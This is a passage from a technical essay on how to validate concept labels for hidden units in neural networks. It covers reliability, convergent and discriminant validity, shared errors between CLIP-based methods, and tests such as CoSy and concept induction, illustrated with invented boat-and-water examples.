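Since nobody can observe $T$, researchers often measure everything twice and correlate the results. This works for people and for language models that sample their answers, but not for CLIP, which always gives the same picture and phrase the same score, so the correlation is 1. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes stability, which any deterministic measure has, from consistency, which it estimates by comparing a measure's results on different parts of the data.

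For CLIP, we can estimate consistency by varying details that shouldn't matter. We write several prompts with the same meaning, such as "a photo of a boat" and "a picture of a boat", and score every image with each of them. If $Y_j$ is the score from prompt $j$ and $X$ is the sum over all $J$ prompts, Cronbach's alpha is

$$\alpha=\frac{J}{J-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j\sigma_{Y_j}^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

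where the variances are over images. When the prompts agree about which images score high, their sum varies far more than the separate scores would suggest, and alpha approaches 1. If all prompts have the same variance and every pair correlates at $r$, the formula becomes

$$\alpha=\frac{Jr}{1+(J-1)r}$$

Varying only the prompts gives too favourable a result, because CLIP compares every prompt with the same image embedding. If the framing of a picture pushes that embedding towards "boat", the scores for all the prompts share the error and therefore agree. We therefore need to vary the picture as well, by cropping or shifting it slightly.

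Suppose two scores for the same pictures correlate at 0.95 when only the prompt differs, but at 0.75 when both the prompt and the crop differ. The reliability of a single score is then about 0.75, not 0.95. Averaging five scores, each with its own prompt and crop, raises the reliability to $5\times0.75/(1+4\times0.75)\approx0.94$, which is above the conventional minimum of 0.9.

The variations must not change the concept. A crop that cuts off the boat changes the right answer, and "ship" is not quite the same concept as "boat". We also need to measure unit activations on the same crops. For human marks, we can compare different annotators.

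Reliability limits how high the correlations in the matrix can be. Xiao and colleagues note that the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, provided their random errors are unrelated. If CLIP's score has a reliability of 0.75 and the human marks 0.60, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.60}\approx0.67$, so a correlation of 0.6 would be close to the maximum.

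But high reliability doesn't make a score valid. If CLIP's "boat" score rises whenever there is water, it will do so for every prompt and almost every crop. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between measures that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measures that are as different as possible. Agreement between two prompts for the same model is near the reliability end. Whether two sources are different enough to test validity depends on their training and likely mistakes.

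### Boat or water? An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Suppose we want to label a hidden unit in a scene classifier. We use CLIP to score a varied set of photographs for "boat" and "water", and we ask people to mark both concepts in the same photographs.

| | CLIP "boat" | CLIP "water" | Human "boat" | Human "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP "water" | 0.66 | | | |
| Human "boat" | 0.60 | 0.28 | | |
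| Human "water" | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.30 | |
| **Unit** | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

The unit correlates at 0.67 with CLIP's "boat" score and 0.50 with its "water" score, so based on CLIP it should be called "boat". Its correlations with the human marks are 0.33 for "boat" and 0.65 for "water", which supports calling it "water" instead. A researcher who used only CLIP would see a clear lead for "boat" and have no reason to doubt that label.

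The rest of the table helps us decide which source to believe:

| Criterion | "Boat" | "Water" |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and people agree on the concept | Met: 0.60 | Met: 0.77 |
| They agree more than different concepts from different sources do | Failed: 0.60 is below 0.64 | Met: 0.77 is above 0.64 and 0.28 |
| They agree more than different concepts from the same source do | Failed: 0.60 is below 0.66 | Met: 0.77 is above 0.66 and 0.30 |

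CLIP's "boat" score has convergent validity because it agrees with people about boats, but it lacks discriminant validity because it agrees slightly better with them about water. A study that reported only the 0.60 agreement on boats would make the score look valid.

We can't apply the criterion about patterns, because two concepts have only one correlation with each other. We would need a third concept, such as "harbour". We can still compare the size of the correlation between boats and water, which is 0.30 according to people and 0.66 according to CLIP.

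CLIP's "boat" score correlates almost as strongly with the human marks for water (0.64) as with CLIP's own "water" score (0.66). Because changing the source of the water score hardly matters, this difference must come mainly from a problem in the "boat" score, not from shared-method variance as in the classmates' ratings.

A regression confirms this. When we predict CLIP's "boat" score from both sets of human marks, the standardised weights are 0.45 for boat and 0.51 for water. For CLIP's "water" score, they are 0.05 for boat and 0.75 for water. The "boat" score therefore measures water about as much as boats, while the "water" score mainly measures water.

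"Water" is therefore the better label, though it may be incomplete. The unit and CLIP's "boat" score still correlate at 0.41 after we control for both sets of human marks, so they must have something else in common that nobody marked, perhaps piers or harbour walls.

The result also depends on how many images we have. With 100 images, a standard test for comparing correlations that share a variable can establish that the unit correlates more with human "water" than with human "boat". The test would need about 1,600 images to show that CLIP's "boat" score correlates more with water (0.64) than with boats (0.60).

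Unequal reliability could also change part of the verdict, because errors in the human marks can look like a fault in CLIP. Boats are often small and easy to miss, so suppose the marks have a reliability of 0.60 for boats and 0.85 for water, while CLIP's scores have 0.90. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling estimates what it would be without random error. CLIP's "boat" score would then correlate at 0.82 with boats and 0.73 with water, which meets the criteria it seemed to fail. The unit would still be a water unit, because correcting for the errors in the marks gives 0.71 for water and 0.43 for boats.

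### The matrix in AI research

Two studies have applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas on a larger scale to evaluate AI. One compares ways of grading explanations, and the other compares benchmarks for whole models. Neither tests whether a given unit carries a given concept.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their cases were 200 concepts from its middle layer, half of them single neurons and half features of a sparse autoencoder. One trait was faithfulness, or how much the model's output changes when the researchers strengthen or remove the concept. The other was readability, or how easily a person can understand the concept, which they estimated from how similar in meaning its associated words are.

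They first checked reliability. The deterministic measures gave identical results when repeated, as expected, but a score from a language model fell below the 0.9 threshold. Three other measures repeated perfectly but failed because their results varied too much between subsets of the text. The same distinction between stability and consistency applies to CLIP.

The remaining measures of faithfulness had an average rank correlation of about 0.5 with one another, but their correlations with the measures of readability were only 0.0 to 0.3. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that faithfulness and readability are distinct, which would mean that a concept can be easy to name without having much effect on what the model does.

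The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Measures of faithfulness agreed more when they used the same way of changing the concept or of measuring the change in output, so part of the 0.5 probably comes from shared methods. The researchers measured faithfulness by intervening on the model and readability by comparing words, so no method measured both traits. The low correlations between faithfulness and readability could therefore come from differences between the traits, between the methods, or both. A full matrix would need at least one method that measures both traits.

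In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Here the models are the cases, and the traits are concepts such as reasoning, refusal and bias. The researchers asked whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models in similar orders.

Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed with one another. But a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark, so the benchmarks converged without distinguishing the concepts. Many safety benchmarks didn't converge. Correlations between benchmarks for the same concept were often close to zero or negative for refusal, the detection of unsafe content, and bias. A word like "bias" may cover several things that needn't go together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that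 the benchmarks are badly made.

They also found that method had strong effects. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a score format predicted agreement about twice as well as sharing a concept (weights of 0.275 and 0.138). When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, its weight was 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer predicted greater agreement. Similarly, a benchmark's results for gender bias resembled its own results for racial bias more than they resembled another benchmark's results for gender bias.

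One of their tests would be easy to adapt to units. To check a benchmark's label, they take its average correlation with benchmarks for a rival concept, ignoring signs, and subtract its average correlation with other benchmarks for its own concept. A positive result favours the rival. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, the result with reasoning as the rival was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is plausible, because a model can get BBQ's questions wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. For example, one question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong, and the right answer is that we can't know.

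For the invented unit, the same calculation gives an average of 0.575 for "water" and 0.50 for "boat", so it favours "water" by 0.075. The margin is small because the average gives CLIP's contaminated "boat" score as much weight as the human marks. The comparison in Desai and colleagues' study also depends on the quality of the benchmarks that share the label, few of which have been validated. Desai and colleagues acknowledge, too, that a model's general ability may raise its results on many benchmarks at once, which makes different concepts look alike.

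Human ratings can also fail the criteria. Xiao and colleagues built a matrix from three experts' ratings of machine-written summaries. Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81. A single expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated almost as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71, although the two are supposed to be different qualities. A language model did worse, because its coherence score correlated more highly with the experts' ratings of fluency (0.75) than with their ratings of coherence (0.65). Boats and water are easier to tell apart than coherence and relevance, but for abstract concepts we should test the human marks as strictly as CLIP's scores.

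### Does the concept have to cause the score?

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden objected to treating validity as a matter of correlations. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They argued that psychologists had confused what validity is with the evidence for it.

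If every photograph with water also contained a boat, and every photograph with a boat contained water, the human marks for the two concepts would be identical. Every measure would then correlate equally with both, and we could not tell from a table of correlations whether a unit detects boats or water. A picture of a boat on a trailer, with no water in view, could still reveal which one the unit detects.

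One reply is that validity belongs to the conclusions we draw from a score, not to the test. Cronbach and Meehl already wrote that we validate "only a principle for making inferences". Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, developed this into a unified theory that covers the meaning of scores and the social consequences of using them. This view helps with units because it separates conclusions that need different evidence. The label "water" may justify predicting that the unit will respond to a lake, without justifying the claim that the network recognises beaches by their water.

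This doesn't fully answer the objection, because many of those conclusions depend on causes. If a unit correlates with water only because it responds to boats, the prediction about a lake without boats will be wrong. The correlation supports the prediction only while boats and water occur together.

A better reply is that we want to know about causes, and correlations are evidence about them. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with a nomological network, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown. We can follow that advice for the invented table by writing down a causal model and checking its predictions. If the boats that people mark were the only link between CLIP's "boat" score and water, the score would correlate with human "water" at about $0.60\times0.30=0.18$.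 The table has 0.64, so this model is wrong. We could fix it by adding either a direct effect of water on the score or a third factor, such as a harbour, that affects both, but these correlations can't determine which is right.

The causal definition also has a gap, because one score can meet it for two concepts. For example, adding a boat to a picture might raise CLIP's "boat" score, and adding water might raise it too. We would still want to know which effect is larger, so the causal approach needs a discriminant comparison, as the matrix does.

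That comparison is easier for images than for people. Psychologists can sometimes change the attribute they want to measure, and Cronbach and Meehl considered such experiments more powerful than repeating a test, but psychologists can't temporarily raise a person's intelligence. With an image editor, a researcher can put a boat on a trailer or remove one from a lake, then measure how much CLIP's score and the unit's activation change. If the unit responds to the lake with or without the boat, "boat" is the wrong label, however well it matched. Whether the network uses the unit's response is a separate causal question.

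## Convergent evidence: which methods are independent of the reference model?

Agreement between CLIP and another method on the label "boat" is weak evidence for the label if both methods confuse boats with water. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a good test only if its methods tend to make different mistakes, so we need to know what each method has in common with CLIP.

### How shared errors raise agreement

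Suppose two measures, $A$ and $B$, each equal the concept $C$ plus an error:

$$A=C+e_A,\qquad B=C+e_B$$

Each error is unrelated to the concept and has the same variance as the concept. Half of each measure's variance then comes from the concept, so each measure correlates with it at $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. If the errors correlate with each other at $\rho$, the two measures correlate at

$$\mathrm{corr}(A,B)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

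| Correlation of the errors | Agreement between $A$ and $B$ | Each measure's correlation with the concept | Correlation of their average with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Agreement between the two measures rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although neither measure improves. The second measure also becomes less useful as agreement rises, because averaging the two can't remove an error they share.

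With human marks for a sample of images, we can estimate how far two models share their errors. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the models' correlations with the marks, and $r_{AB}$ their correlation with each other. The parts of their scores that the marks don't predict correlate at

$$\rho=\frac{r_{AB}-r_Ar_B}{\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}}$$

For example, if two models' "boat" scores each correlate with the annotators' marks at 0.60, unrelated errors would make the scores correlate with each other at 0.36. If they actually correlate at 0.80, the estimate of $\rho$ is 0.69. This estimate is too high if the annotators missed boats that both models detected, because those correct detections are counted as shared errors.

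### What two methods can share

Two methods can make the same mistake because they have one or more of these things in common:

- **Training pairs.** Models that learn from similar images and captions can pick up the same false association, such as the one between skis and "snow".
- **Image encoder.** If an image encoder gives two pictures nearly the same embedding, no score based on that embedding can separate them.
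- **Text encoder.** If a text encoder places "crane" near the bird when we mean the machine, every method that uses it starts from the wrong concept.
- **Probing images.** In Bouanani and colleagues' example of cats in cartons, even a perfect cat detector would support the label "cat" for the carton unit.
- **Concept set.** Two methods that choose from the same list will both miss a word that isn't on it.

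The table applies this list to five ways of checking a label from CLIP-Dissect. The first four test a label that CLIP has already chosen, so they can't provide a better word.

| Check | Training pairs | Image encoder | Text encoder | Probing images | Concept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP again, on new photographs | Same | Same | Same | New | Same |
| SigLIP, on the same photographs | Similar | Different | Different | Same | Same |
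| People, on the same photographs | None | None | None | Same | Same |
| CoSy, with its usual generator | Similar | Different | Related | New, generated | Same |
| Concept induction | None | None | None | Its own annotated set | Different |

### Human annotation

Human raters don't depend on CLIP's networks or training data, so they are the most independent judges of anything visible in a photograph, but they are expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three raters check one label against all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600. They reduced this to 72 cents by showing two raters 90 images.

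A random sample of 90 images would usually contain no examples of a rare concept, so they used SigLIP to choose the images. They measured the unit's activation and SigLIP's score as differences from their averages, multiplied the two, and selected each image with a probability roughly proportional to the absolute value of the product. The results described earlier as coming from people alone therefore also depend partly on SigLIP.

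Suppose SigLIP detects a concept in 50 of the 50,000 images and misses it in a few others. Among images that activate the unit equally, each of the 50 is about 1,000 times as likely to be shown to the raters as one that SigLIP missed. The final calculation corrects for this on average over many samples by giving more weight to images that were unlikely to be chosen. But a single sample of 90 will usually contain none of the missed images, so the raters can't correct those errors.

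Oikarinen and colleagues also tried choosing images by the unit's activation alone. This was less accurate than using SigLIP but still much better than random sampling. Activation alone is the better choice for checking a web-trained model independently.

Raters also make mistakes, and collecting more ratings removes only the mistakes they don't share. Oikarinen and colleagues' way of combining ratings assumes that each rater errs independently and at the same rate on every image. But all the raters may miss a boat that is only a speck on the horizon. The researchers also warn that non-expert raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

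How well people agree depends on what we ask them. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers independently judged interpretations of 40 language-model features. Their plausibility ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.84, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When they chose a relation label for each feature, they agreed on 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.58. We should therefore measure agreement separately for "boat" and "elegant".

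### A second vision-language model

SigLIP has its own image and text encoders, but it was trained on web data similar to CLIP's, so it may have learned some of the same mistakes. It broadly agrees with human raters about which labelling methods work best, but this doesn't show whether it would catch a particular error, such as a ski unit labelled "snow".

Language models that judge explanations may agree with each other partly because they share errors. *C²R* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict from an explanation whether a feature would activate. GPT-5-mini's scores correlated with people's at 0.74, and with those of GPT-5, a model from the same company, at 0.81 to 0.94. Shared errors could explain the higher correlation with GPT-5, but so could noise in the human judgements, and the two comparisons may not cover the same scores.

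Two studies that use SigLIP can also rank labelling methods differently. Zaigrajew and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues both graded labels for the last hidden layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 by correlating activations with SigLIP's output. Of the three labelling methods that appear in both studies, Oikarinen and colleagues found the highest correlation for CLIP-Dissect, followed by INVERT and then Describe-and-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues found the reverse order.

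One possible reason is that Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP's estimate of the probability that a concept is present, whereas Zaigrajew and colleagues used its similarity score. For a rare concept, the probability is close to zero for most images, but the similarity still varies among them. The two correlations therefore measure different things, even though both use the same kind of model.

### Testing a label on generated images

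CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, avoids the original probing images by generating new ones. Kopf and colleagues test a label in three steps:

1. An image generator draws pictures of the label, such as 50 pictures of a submarine.
2. The target network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. A score compares the unit's activations on the two sets.

They use two scores. The AUC is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does, so 0.5 means no difference. The mean activation difference, or MAD, measures the size of the difference:

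$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}}-\bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the unit's mean activation and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of its activations on the control photographs.

Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, but this is an easy test. Oikarinen and colleagues found that neither of CoSy's scores reliably detects a label that is too broad or too narrow.

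Kopf and colleagues then tested labels for 50 hidden units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. These are the average AUCs for four of them:

| Network | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

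INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses labels by their AUC on dataset images. CLIP-Dissect did better than INVERT by MAD on all four convolutional networks, including both ResNet-50s. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the generator, since some of MILAN's labels, such as "similar patterns", are hard to depict.

CoSy is less independent of CLIP than it appears. Kopf and colleagues considered two image generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Cascade, and both use CLIP text encoders. SDXL uses one from OpenAI and a larger one from the open-source project OpenCLIP, and Stable Cascade uses the larger one. OpenCLIP trained that encoder on LAION-2B, a collection of web images and captions whose creators had removed pairs that CLIP scored as poor matches. Kopf and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how closely the generated images resembled real ones, and chose between generators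 and between prompts on that basis.

CoSy doesn't necessarily repeat all of CLIP's mistakes. SDXL mainly uses the encoders' representations of individual words, not the single embedding that CLIP compares with a picture, and it has its own network for producing images. INVERT doesn't use CLIP at all, yet its labels score about as well as CLIP-Dissect's on most networks, so CoSy doesn't obviously favour labels made with CLIP. Kopf and colleagues also confirmed that output units respond similarly to generated and real pictures of their class. That comparison doesn't use CLIP as a judge, but it covers only ImageNet classes.

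The other things that appear in generated pictures are probably a bigger problem than the text encoder. A generator asked for a boat will usually draw it on water, because that's how boats appear in its training images. A unit that responds only to water would then get a high score for "boat". Ji and colleagues, whose SIEVE method uses a similar test, acknowledge that the generator's training data can influence its pictures. Changing the text encoder wouldn't solve this, but requesting pictures of boats on trailers and of lakes without boats could expose the mistake.

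### Concept induction

Concept induction finds labels by logical reasoning, without a neural network. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, applied it to a late layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten types of scene. The photographs came from ADE20K, whose annotations list the objects in each image. For each of the layer's 64 units, the method works as follows:

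1. It collects positive images, which activate the unit to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative images, which reach at most 20%.
2. It links the objects in these images to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
3. It searches for a class, or a combination such as "mountain and bushes", that fits the positive images but not the negative ones.

The measure of fit, called coverage, is the proportion of images that the class sorts correctly:

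$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{positives that fit}+\text{negatives that don't fit}}{\text{all positives and negatives}}$$

Fourteen units never activated. The labels for the other 50 had a coverage of at least 0.96, but this is weak evidence when negative images are much more common than positive ones. With 20 positives and 980 negatives, a class that fits no image has a coverage of 0.98. One unit's label, "paper towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new pictures of these objects activated the unit.

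The more informative test uses new images. Dalal and colleagues downloaded up to 200 images per label from Google Images. They kept a label if more than 80% of one batch of its images activated the unit, apparently counting any activation above zero. They then used a Mann-Whitney test on the remaining images to check whether the unit's activations ranked higher for its own label than for other labels. They did the same for labels from CLIP-Dissect and from GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in the positive and negative images.

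| Method | Units with a label | Passed the 80% cut-off | Also passed the statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 50 | 20 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 27 | 25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 48 | 8 | 8 |

The first step removed 30 of the 50 labels, so the pass rate of 19 out of 20 covers only labels that had already been screened. GPT-4's labels passed for more units than concept induction's did, but Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction, partly because it produced a greater variety of confirmed labels.

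Passing both steps doesn't show that a unit is specific to its label. The unit labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway) responded to 95.5% of pictures for that label but also to 85.0% of pictures for other labels. The first step doesn't use responses to other pictures, and the second can detect a small difference with enough images.

Dalal and colleagues address this with error margins, which give the percentage of unrelated pictures that activate a unit above a chosen level. For the unit labelled "buffet", 12.4% of unrelated pictures produced more than 20% of the maximum activation. How often the unit wrongly signals a buffet also depends on how common buffets are, so this figure doesn't support their interpretation that activation above this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. Suppose one image in 100 shows a buffet and activates the unit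 above the level. About 12 of the other 99 images will also do so, which means about 92% of the images above the level won't show a buffet.

Concept induction is useful as a check on CLIP because people identified the objects and a separate hierarchy supplied the words. But it can only use objects that somebody has annotated, and it can't separate things that always occur together in the annotated images. It labelled one unit "lid, soap dispenser", while GPT-4 labelled the same unit "Bathroom", and both labels passed the test. The test pictures are less independent of CLIP than the labels are, because image search relies partly on the text around pictures on the web, which is much like the captions CLIP learned from. The pass rates also assume that the search results really show what the label names.

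*Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets* (Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler) repeated the procedure with newly trained networks. On the original ten types of scene, 15 of the 19 labels that passed the first step also passed the second. On three other sets of scenes, the results were 17 of 23, 19 of 19 and 7 of 8. A fourth set produced 15 confirmed labels.

The method therefore regularly produces labels that pass its own test, but this doesn't resolve the doubts about the test. In one network, ten of the 17 confirmed labels were "mountain", although only one of its ten scene types was a mountain scene. In the network with the most scene types, only eight of the 64 units passed the first step. The same research group also ran the replication, so an independent one would be stronger evidence.

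### How often do labelling methods agree?

Agreement between two labelling methods can be strong evidence that a label is right if the methods' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each method labels 60% of units correctly, and their wrong answers are scattered over thousands of words. They will agree on about 36% of units, and almost all of those labels will be right. If they instead choose the same wrong word in half the cases where both are wrong, they will agree on 44% of units, and only 82% of those labels will be right. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every unit, but only 60% of the labels will be right.

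The large comparisons by Kopf and colleagues, Oikarinen and colleagues, and Zaigrajew and colleagues mainly report average scores, which don't show how often two methods agree on the same unit. Dalal and colleagues published the labels that CLIP-Dissect, GPT-4 and concept induction gave to each unit, so we can count how often they agree. CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 gave the same label to only two of the 48 units they both labelled, one as "bathroom" and the other as "bedroom". For at least a dozen units, one of these two methods named a room and the other an outdoor scene. Concept induction never gave the same label as either of them, which is less surprising because it names objects while they mostly name places.

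These figures probably underestimate how often CLIP-Dissect agrees with other methods. For 31 of its 48 labels, pictures of the labelled concept activated the unit less often than unrelated pictures did, which is no better than we would expect from random labels. CLIP-Dissect did much better on other networks in CoSy, so the poor result may be specific to this network or to how the researchers applied the method.

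Concept induction and GPT-4 usually gave compatible labels, such as "cross walk" and "Street Scene". But both worked from the same annotated objects and the same positive images, so they could share mistakes caused by those images. When they disagreed, new pictures sometimes showed which label fit better. For example, concept induction labelled one unit "skyscraper", while GPT-4 labelled it "Home Interior". Pictures of skyscrapers activated the unit 98.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for home interiors.

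In other cases, the test accepted labels that seem incompatible. For one unit, it accepted "slope" from concept induction, "dining" from CLIP-Dissect and "Outdoor Scenery" from GPT-4. For another, it accepted both "bathroom" and "Living Room". These units may respond to several things, or the test may be too lenient to reject a wrong label.

Van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemini Flash's and GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the same language-model features. The explanations were similar in meaning, but their scores weren't always consistent. The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For the larger of the two language models they studied, the correlation was 0.85 with the detection test but only 0.13 with fuzzing.

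Similar explanations are only limited evidence that they are right, because this comparison used different explainers but took the passages from the same source. If a feature responds to exclamation marks and every passage containing one is also sarcastic, both explainers may output "sarcasm". A more independent comparison would also give each explainer passages from a different collection.

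## Discriminant evidence: could another label, or no concept, fit as well?

Two explainers can both label a feature "sarcasm" even though "exclamation marks" fits it just as well. To rule out rival labels, we have to score them too. The measure must give wrong labels lower scores than the right one, and many common measures do not.

### "Pet" or "animal"?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by Oikarinen and colleagues describes an imaginary unit that responds only to dogs and cats. The example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The probing set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. We can score a label by recall (the share of activating pictures that show the concept), precision (the share of pictures of the concept that activate the unit), or intersection over union (IoU).

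| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only a unit's top images are measuring recall, which is why they accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

Testing a unit only on pictures of its label has the opposite weakness, because it measures precision, which can't tell "pet" from "dog".

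### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests on this example. The Missing Labels Test makes a correct concept too specific by deleting about half of its labels, and the Extra Labels Test makes it too general by adding labels at random until there are about twice as many.

A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in both tests. The researchers required this for real units from vision and language models and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The table covers 12 of the 18 measures and gives the share of real units whose score fell.

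| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC, predicting the unit from the concept | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
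| AUC, predicting the concept from the unit | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit responds equally to all 50 pictures of one ImageNet class and to none of the other 49,950. If we delete half of the class's labels, the unit still responds more strongly to each labelled picture than to the 49,950 others, and equally to the 25 pictures that lost their labels. The AUC for predicting the concept therefore falls only from 1 to 0.99975, while correlation falls to 0.71 and IoU to 0.5.

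The last row of the table matters for language models because OpenAI scored its explanations of GPT-2's neurons on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample but fails on such a mixture, because the many top-activating passages make it behave like recall. Results for WPMI, the measure CLIP-Dissect uses, were inconclusive because it passed with some settings but not others.

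The measures that passed also tended to score higher on units whose concept is known, such as output units. Here a score of 1 means that every correct pairing of unit and label ranked above every incorrect one. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, recall 0.67 and Spearman's rank correlation 0.09.

Oikarinen and colleagues call passing the tests "necessary (not sufficient)" for a reliable measure. Both tests use correct labels, so they can't reveal errors in CLIP's scores. A measure that passes can still choose concepts badly when it uses those scores instead, as cosine similarity did in CLIP-Dissect. One likely reason is that CLIP's scores, unlike labels of 0 and 1, are rarely near zero. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

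### Concepts that always occur together

No measure in the table can separate "boat" from "water" if the two always appear together. Even IoU could not separate "pet" from "animal" if we removed the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

A few images in the probing set that contain one concept without the other may not be enough to tell the two apart. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain boats, 100 contain water, and 95 contain both. Only ten images then contain just one of the two. A noisy water unit that correlates with "water" at 0.30 would correlate with "boat" at about 0.28, and chance could easily reverse that order.

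Mislabeling a unit can have serious consequences in medicine. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector with a unit labeled "lung opacity" that actually responds to one hospital's markings on the X-rays. If every X-ray with opacity came from that hospital, more X-rays from the same source would not expose the mistake.

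We need images that break the link, ideally with equal numbers of every combination. Here are the average activations of three made-up units:

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lake without a boat | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Boat on a trailer | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Empty car park | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The balanced set distinguishes the three units, which would look alike on ordinary photographs, where boats are nearly always on water. For unit A, adding water raises the activation by 6 on average and adding a boat raises it by 1, so "water" is the better label. For unit B, the effects are reversed, so "boat" is the better label. Unit C activates only when both are present, so "boat on water" fits it and neither word alone does.

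Pictures that show boats without water, or water without boats, can introduce new associations. Boats on trailers often appear with roads and cars, and an image editor that removes a boat may leave a smudge that affects the unit. To test whether editing itself affects the unit, we can make an irrelevant edit of the same size, such as repainting a patch of empty lake. People should also confirm what each picture shows.

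Some concepts can't be fully separated. An ordinary boat, for example, always has a hull. We can show the unit a hull under construction, but a weak response could be due to the missing deck or to the unusual picture. In such cases the label should be no more specific than the evidence supports, for example "boat or hull".

### How good a match can chance produce?

A word may also fit a unit by luck, because the method tries so many. Suppose a unit's activations are pure noise, and we correlate them with the scores for $M$ unrelated words over $N$ images. For any one word, the correlation is zero on average, with a standard deviation of

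$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

With 1,000 images this is about 0.032. The correlations roughly follow a normal distribution. Let $q$ be the probability that a given word's correlation exceeds some level $r$. The probability that none of the $M$ words exceeds it is then

$$(1-q)^M\approx e^{-Mq}$$

To find the typical best match, we set this to one half, which gives $q=\ln 2/M$. For 20,000 words, $q$ is about 0.000035. A normal variable has that probability of exceeding its mean by at least 3.98 standard deviations, so the typical best correlation is $3.98\times0.032\approx0.13$. The best correlation exceeds 0.14 in one case in 20.

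| Images | Independent words | Typical best correlation with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.13 |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |

The number of images matters much more than the length of the word list. A best match of 0.13 is far above chance with 50,000 images, but it is no evidence for a label with 1,000.

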